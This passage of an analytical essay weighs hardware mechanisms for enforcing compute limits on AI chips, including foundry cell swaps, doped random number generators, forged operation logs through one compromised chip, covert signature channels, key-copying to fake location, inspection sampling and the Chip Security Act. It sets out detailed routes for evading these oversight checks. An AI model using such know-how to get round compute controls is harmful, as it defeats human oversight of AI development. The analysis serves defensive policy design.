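The 2023 result is little evidence of how the check would perform against a skilled attacker, because the replacement cells were chosen more or less at random and an attacker would choose a cell that looks like the original. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. They found five pairs with identical via patterns at 28 nm, one at 40 nm and one at 90 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm had a similarity score of 0.97.

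Most of the cells that look alike have opposite functions. For example, an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, can look the same as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Their connections are in the same places, so an attacker can swap one for the other without moving any wires.

To show what this could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered layouts of Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the core treat every program as fully privileged. On a guarantee processor, any rule program could then read the signing key, even though the proofs about Ibex's RTL would still be true. An equivalence checker run on the altered layout would find the swaps immediately, but the attacker has no reason to provide that layout.

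Neither version was manufactured. The 28 nm version is more convincing because it uses cells with identical patterns. At 65 nm, the new method missed about half of the swaps for two of the ten most similar pairs of cells and no more than about a fifth for the others. Even at a 50% miss rate, all three swaps would go undetected only one time in eight, although inspectors would have thousands of false alarms to sort through. A simple functional test would also expose both versions, because both let an unprivileged program read protected memory. Adding a trigger would prevent this, but would require many more swaps.

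Designers can make swapped cells easier to detect by telling their tools not to use any cell that has a lookalike. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm Ibex increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and worsened its timing by 0.047%. The foundry could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would not look like the cell it replaced. A guarantee processor project should exclude cells that have lookalikes, and could publish the list of excluded cells with the design.

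### Altered doping

Factories add small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how each transistor conducts, a process called doping. Changing the doping can alter what a circuit does while its visible shapes stay the same.

The random number generator would be an attractive target. Suppose altered transistors fix 96 of the 128 random bits from which a guarantee processor generates its signing key. If the device hashes those bits first, the key looks random, but there are only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible keys. Someone who knew the fixed bits and could test a million keys a second would find the right one within 72 minutes. Proofs of the signing code would not rule out this attack, because they assume that the generator works correctly.

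Some electron microscope techniques can reveal doping. Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole chip at uniform quality would be costly and difficult, so they suggest this only where the required assurance justifies the expense. Their threat model excludes doping changes and covers only attackers who swap cells from the foundry's own library. They think no practical defence would be feasible against an attacker who could change anything. This restriction makes sense if the attacker is someone who intercepts a design file. But a guarantee processor may come from a foundry influenced by a government that wants the processor to fail, so its designers cannot rely on this restriction.

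### Scans of random chips

Scanning randomly chosen chips, the first of Petrie and Aarne's remedies, expands the trusted computing base to include the layout file, the microscope and its software, the people who choose the chips, and everyone who handles them on the way to the laboratory. Each government could reduce what it has to trust by choosing its own samples and scanning them in its own laboratory.

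The remaining assumption is that the surviving chips match the ones the inspectors destroyed. This is more plausible because a set of masks prints the same pattern on every chip. But a foundry with a second set could mix altered chips into the supply, so inspectors should choose samples from finished deliveries rather than from a batch the foundry offers. The number they need to scan depends on how many altered chips it would take to matter.

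Methods that leave the chip intact would avoid this assumption. X-rays can produce detailed three-dimensional images, but Dorschel and colleagues note that this has so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Infrared imaging uses light that passes through silicon. It needs much simpler equipment but shows less detail.

### FPGAs

Because an FPGA consists largely of identical logic blocks, inspectors can compare each block with its neighbours, even without the manufacturer's layout. However, this would not reveal a change the factory made to every block.

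Hiding the important circuits from the factory gives only limited protection. Suppose an FPGA has 1,000 blocks, and the comparison that enforces a compute limit occupies ten of them at a random location. A factory that sabotaged one block would have a 1% chance of hitting the comparison. It would do better to sabotage the loader that reads the configuration into the chip. The whole circuit description passes through the loader, so a trojan there might recognise the comparison wherever it was placed.

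With an FPGA, the trusted computing base therefore also includes the loader, the memory that stores the configuration, and the software that creates the configuration. Equivalence checking could check the software's output if the manufacturer documented the configuration format, but many manufacturers keep the format secret. A flexHEG project should choose only an FPGA whose configuration format is public.

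### Three manufacturers

Majority voting reduced the chance of a compromised decision from 10% to 2.8% in the earlier example. But voting does not protect a secret that all three processors hold, such as a signing key, because any one hostile processor can leak it. The chance that at least one of the three is hostile is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so the key would be less safe than on a single processor.

Giving each processor its own key would solve this. A government would accept a certificate only if two of the three processors had signed it, so a forger would again have to compromise two. The developer's data is harder to protect because all three processors need to see it. The device could require two processors to agree on every outgoing message, which would stop a hostile processor from sending the data out directly. However, each processor's signature would be different, so the device could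 not check the signatures by comparing them. In schemes such as ECDSA, the signer chooses a random number for each signature, and a hostile processor could choose it to hide a few bits of data in the signature.

This remedy adds the voting circuit and the connections that keep the processors in step to the trusted computing base. It also requires trusting that no government controls two of the manufacturers. Given one bit from each processor, the voting circuit only has to compute (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*) OR (*b* AND *c*). A factory could make it with an old process whose large features are easy to inspect.

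### Accelerators that never get a guarantee processor

Correctly manufactured guarantee processors can't restrict accelerators that never get one. If a factory makes a million accelerators and 1% disappear before assembly, somebody has 10,000 unrestricted chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in less than 12 days. Factories also discard faulty chips, so working ones could leave as scrap. Inspectors would need to count the chips on each wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once) and watch the rejects being destroyed.

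Petrie and Aarne point out that putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's die would put both on the same mask. A foundry that wanted to leave the guarantee processor out of some chips would need different masks or a way to disable it later. A chip-scale enclosure could also be added early in the supply chain, leaving less time for tampering.

If the guarantee processor is built into a proprietary accelerator, outsiders would have to audit it there, and the accelerator is made with a much finer process than any in the imaging studies. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guarantee processor a dedicated block with a public design. But that block would depend on the closed circuits around it for its clock, power and reset signal. If one of those circuits could hold the block in reset while the accelerator kept working, the checks would never run, even if the published design were correct.

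Cryptographic pairing, which Petrie and colleagues mention only in a footnote, would keep the guarantee processor on a separate chip. One version could work like this:

1. The factory permanently writes the public key of one guarantee processor into the accelerator.
2. At every start, the accelerator sends that processor a new random number.
3. The processor signs the number, and the two chips agree on a temporary secret key.
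4. The accelerator accepts only instructions and data that the processor has authenticated with this key.

Without the fourth step, the owner could let the guarantee processor answer at start-up and then disconnect it. The accelerator also has to stay locked until the factory writes the key, or a thief could take it before pairing and use it. But factories test chips before assembly, so they need a test mode that works without a guarantee processor. That mode should run only short, fixed tests, and the factory should disable it permanently afterwards.

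Engineers could try to prove that the accelerator does no other work without authenticated instructions. The lock that enforces this would be much smaller than a whole guarantee processor, so pairing seems the better compromise. But the lock would still be inside the proprietary chip, and auditors would have to check every debugging port and test circuit that might bypass it.

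## A state that owns 100,000 chips: what verification adds

Suppose the factory has built every chip correctly and paired each accelerator with a guarantee processor. A state installs 100,000 of these devices and agrees not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, its fleet could reach that limit in less than 12 days. The state secretly wants to train a model with 10²⁷ operations.

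Aarne and Petrie list compute caps as one way to keep a single state from getting too far ahead in AI. They think these caps would be relatively feasible, although better algorithms would let developers get more from the same number of operations.

### From 32,000 altered chips to one

The most direct plan is to disable the guarantee processors on enough chips to do the whole run. If the state can wait a year, it needs about 32,000 altered chips running at full speed, or about 80,000 running at 40% of full speed.

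A better plan needs only one chip whose guarantee processor the state controls. Each device accepts the operation log that arrives with data from another device, and the theorem about these logs assumes that every device copies its log faithfully. The state could train a model on its other chips up to the limit, then send it through the compromised chip, which would pass it on with a log showing almost no work, as if it were a new model filled with random numbers. The other chips would restart, load the model and train it for another 10²⁶ operations. Nine such transfers would be enough to reach 10²⁷. At 100 gigabytes a second, each transfer of a model the size of Llama 3 would take about eight seconds.

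Asking three random devices to confirm the total after the run, as suggested earlier for stolen keys, would not help. Honest devices would sign the false total too, because they received a false log.

One defence is to pick three devices at random before each run, require them to take part, and accept a model only if all three have signed its log. Every device would also have to generate new models itself from a published random seed, so that nobody could pass off an old model as a new one. Even if the state controlled 32,000 devices, all three of those picked would be corrupt in only about 3% of runs.

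Exploiting a software flaw might not require opening any chips. If the state finds a message that lets it take over the guarantee processor, it can send that message to all 100,000 chips.

### What each attack costs

Petrie and Aarne say that how well a physical attack scales depends on its success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. They do not put numbers on these, so the figures here are assumptions that only show how the comparison works:

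- Finding a usable flaw in unproved firmware costs $5 million, and using it on another chip costs almost nothing.
- Developing a way past the enclosure costs $20 million. Each attempt then costs $5,000, and one in five destroys a $30,000 chip.
- If engineers prove the firmware and kernel correct, finding a flaw in whatever the proof leaves out costs $200 million.

To get 32,000 working altered chips, the state would have to try to alter 40,000. The attempts would cost $200 million and the 8,000 ruined chips another $240 million. Including development, the total would be $460 million.

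| Attack | Unproved code | Proved code | Proved code and three signatures on each log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, reused on every chip | $5 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| One chip opened and its key copied | $20 million | $20 million | Does not work |
| 32,000 chips altered | $460 million | $460 million | $460 million |
| **Cheapest attack** | **$5 million** | **$20 million** | **$200 million** |

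Verification makes the software attack 40 times as expensive, but the state can open one chip instead, so it pays only four times as much. Getting the rest of the benefit also requires fixing the protocol.

If copying a key were as cheap as it was in the TEE.fail attack, proving the firmware correct would add nothing, because the state would have no reason to look for a software flaw.

Formal verification adds little to the cost of altering chips one by one. A fault-resistance proof like the one for Secure Ibex might make the first successful glitch harder to find, but technicians would have to get through every enclosure with or without the proof.

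The software attack is also easier to keep secret. If everyone involved has an independent 1% chance of exposing the project, the chance that somebody does is about 10% with ten programmers and 87% with 200 technicians. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for such projects, for example by watching for changes in the behaviour of a rival's AI researchers or for unexplained buildings in satellite images.

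### Inspecting 300 chips

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors check 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so checking 300 would give about the same chance for a million chips.

| Altered chips | Time for those chips alone to do 10²⁶ operations | Chance that 300 inspections find one |
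|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 3,000 years | 0.3% |
| 100 | 32 years | 26% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 95% |
| 32,000 | 36 days | Over 99.9% |

Inspection therefore works well against a state that needs many altered chips for their computing power. A thousand of them would have to run for more than three years just to reach the legal limit. But inspection is almost useless against the single chip that shortens the log. It also does little against a software attack, which may leave no physical trace and might disappear from memory when the device restarts.

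These figures assume that inspectors notice the alteration whenever they check an altered chip. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips falls from 95% to 78%, and they would need to check about 600 chips to bring it back to 95%.

The state might also report altered chips as lost. Aarne and Petrie point out that this excuse works only if chips really go missing at a noticeable rate. A state that hid 1% of its chips would, on average, fail to produce three of the 300 that inspectors asked for. If honest owners lose one chip in 1,000, an honest state would fail to produce three or more in fewer than one in 200 such inspections.

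Aarne and Petrie also suggest that devices log when they were switched off, so that inspectors can ask about unexplained gaps. This would be most useful if technicians have to cut the power to alter a chip. Engineers could prove that the firmware never deletes an entry from this log, but the proof would still assume that the clock and power sensor work correctly.

Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing about one in 1,000 finished devices at the factory. They calculate that this would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63% of the time. That figure is correct for the chance that at least one of the compromised devices is sampled, but their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance that none is.

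### Once the state stops hiding

A state that decides to break the agreement openly needs to attack the devices only if they enforce the limit. If they only verify claims, the state can stop producing certificates and train whatever it likes.

Speed then matters more than secrecy. Suppose 100 teams can each attempt four chips a day, and one attempt in five still fails. They would free 320 chips a day, or 32,000 in 100 days. In that time, the freed chips would do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. With a software flaw, the state could free all 100,000 chips on the first day and do 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the same period, about six times as many. Enclosures that disabled most of the chips when technicians opened them would widen the gap.

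In Aarne and Petrie's worst case, a state secretly finds such a flaw, uses it, and then refuses to sign any change to the rules. Its chips would be unrestricted while everyone else's were still restricted. In the earlier example of five governments, one government could block an update only if all five had to sign. But even an approved repair might come too late, because the state already controls its own devices and has no reason to install it. This makes it unusually valuable to remove flaws before delivery.

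Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. If one side leaves a verification agreement, the other can respond immediately, whereas under enforcement it first has to unlock its own chips.

In one model, two blocs value winning an AI race 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power. If defecting first gives a 75% chance of winning, a risk of catastrophe of about 10% could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement.

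A simplified version shows how a software flaw could matter. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or catastrophe 0. If *p* is the chance of winning and *c* the risk of catastrophe, defecting is worth 1.5 × *p* × (1 − *c*). With *p* at 75%, defecting is worth less than keeping the agreement once *c* exceeds 11%, close to Aarne and Petrie's result. If a flaw freed the whole fleet at once and raised *p* to 90%, that threshold would rise to 26%. If the state had to open chips one by one and *p* fell to two-thirds, defecting would gain nothing even with no risk of catastrophe. Proving the software correct is therefore worth more in an agreement that relies on enforcement.

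### Proof, openness or checks outside the chip

Dalrymple is the most prominent advocate of proof in this debate. The best argument for his view is that proof, like the software attack, has a fixed cost. Suppose it takes 100 person-years at $300,000 each, or $30 million. That is $300 a chip for 100,000 chips, or 1% of the price assumed earlier, and $30 a chip for a million. Petrie and Aarne guess roughly that developers would tolerate an increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, and more if regulation required it.

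Verification also benefits the chips' owner, because a flaw that lets the owner escape the rules might also let a rival shut down all 100,000 chips. Petrie and Aarne warn that a hostile state could use flaws in flexHEG to sabotage accelerators, either by stopping them or by introducing subtle errors, as the Stuxnet computer worm did to Iranian centrifuges.

Aarne and Petrie expect the firmware and the guarantee processor's logical design to be particularly suitable for checking after the fact, and physical defences to be much less suitable. They also name seL4, OpenTitan and Caliptra as projects that an internationally trusted design might use directly. This is closer to proposing a verified kernel for flexHEG than Dalrymple's talk was, but they present seL4 as an example of open-source development and do not discuss its proofs.

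Their own plan relies mainly on openness. They argue that an unhurried, open process with expert review could produce much more secure chips than commercial developers do, who are in a hurry and whose customers cannot easily judge security. They would publish even the factory's oversight procedures. The main attackers would be the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep out independent reviewers.

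The RP2350 contest is good evidence for this approach. Raspberry Pi paid $80,000 in prizes and learned of four attacks that a proof of functional correctness would probably have missed. A flexHEG project could run such a contest as soon as it had a prototype, while the design was still changing too quickly to prove. But a state might pay far more than $20,000 for a flaw that works on a whole fleet, so the people who find the best flaws may not enter. It seems sensible to publish and test everything first, then prove the small part that every chip shares and nobody can replace.

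The case for checks outside the chip starts from the owner's physical access to it. Petrie and Aarne trace the idea of AI chips that need regular authorisation to sources including reports that RAND and CNAS published in January 2024. CNAS already recognised then that physical access was a weakness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's scheme avoids the problem by putting the checking equipment in guarded rooms. For example, a network tap could copy the traffic between servers to computers that each side had brought. If one of those computers was faulty, its owner could replace it without touching the 100,000 accelerators.

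This arrangement would also make formal verification more useful. Proofs about a device hold only if nobody interferes with the hardware. That is much more plausible for a few machines under joint guard than for a chip its owner has had for five years. Engineers could prove that a tap only copies data and that the checking computer releases only its verdict.

But taps between racks do not capture work inside a rack, and the state can expel the guards and cut the cables on the day it leaves the agreement. After that, only a device on the chip could still restrict the state. Outside checks are therefore most useful against a state that cheats in secret. The case for an on-chip limit depends on whether the enclosure can withstand a state that attacks it openly.

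### When flaws become cheaper to find

AI models that search code for flaws would reduce the $5 million in the first row of the cost table. If they cut it to $50,000, hardly any state would bother to open chips while the firmware remained unproved.

Defenders can run the same AI models first and fix what they find, which is a good reason to test the device with the best models available before manufacture. But a chip that ships in 2027 may still be in use in 2032, when its owner will have better models and no wish to install fixes. A proof covers every input in its formal model of the device, so a better search in 2032 cannot find a counterexample unless the proof or one of its assumptions is wrong.

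The state would then look for bugs in whatever the proof leaves out. Heiser's rule of thumb implies about two to five bugs in seL4's roughly 1,500 lines of unproved boot and assembly code, though perhaps not all of them would be exploitable. The audit before seL4's release 17.0.0 found problems in code outside the proofs. If the $200 million cost of an attack on proved code falls as quickly as the $5 million cost does, verification could lose most of its advantage, so a project should keep the unproved part as small as possible.

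AI models could also search for harmful combinations of permitted commands, like those that exposed the IBM 4758's keys. But they could help engineers write proofs too. If governments revised the rules every ten minutes, as Dalrymple suggests they might, automated proof would probably be the only kind fast enough to check each revision.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

The measures closest to adoption in the United States concern where chips are rather than what they compute. In May 2025, eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to countries such as China. A House committee advanced it in March 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December the relevant congressional leaders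 had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible security mechanisms, but does not mention formal verification. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) explains that under the committee's version, the Commerce Department chooses the mechanism and any one is enough. The department could therefore choose audits, which need no new software. The budget office expects the extra work to take ten full-time employees and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

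Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random. The 95% figure for 300 inspections depends on inspectors choosing the chips without warning. If the owner knows the date and can choose which chips to show, the chance of catching an altered one could fall to zero.

The committee's version gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism, using techniques feasible at the time. That would favour existing products over a newly verified device. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called even the bill's location-tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's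 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software had been optional. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the state in this example owns, and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery.

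Nvidia's post introducing the service describes an open-source program that runs on the GPUs' host server and sends Nvidia readings such as temperature and power use. The program only reads data and cannot change the server's configuration. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the GPU also signs measurements of its firmware, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values daily or on demand. The post does not mention formal verification or explain how the service determines a chip's location.

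Anyone can read the program's code, but the owner controls the server that runs it and might feed the program false readings. The GPU's signature is harder to fake, but it only shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware and does not limit what the chip computes.

Some proposals would locate a chip by timing a signed reply to a server's request. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the request must have come from no more than 300 kilometres away. But the timing only shows where the signing key is. An owner who had copied the key could reply from a computer near the server while the chip worked on another continent.
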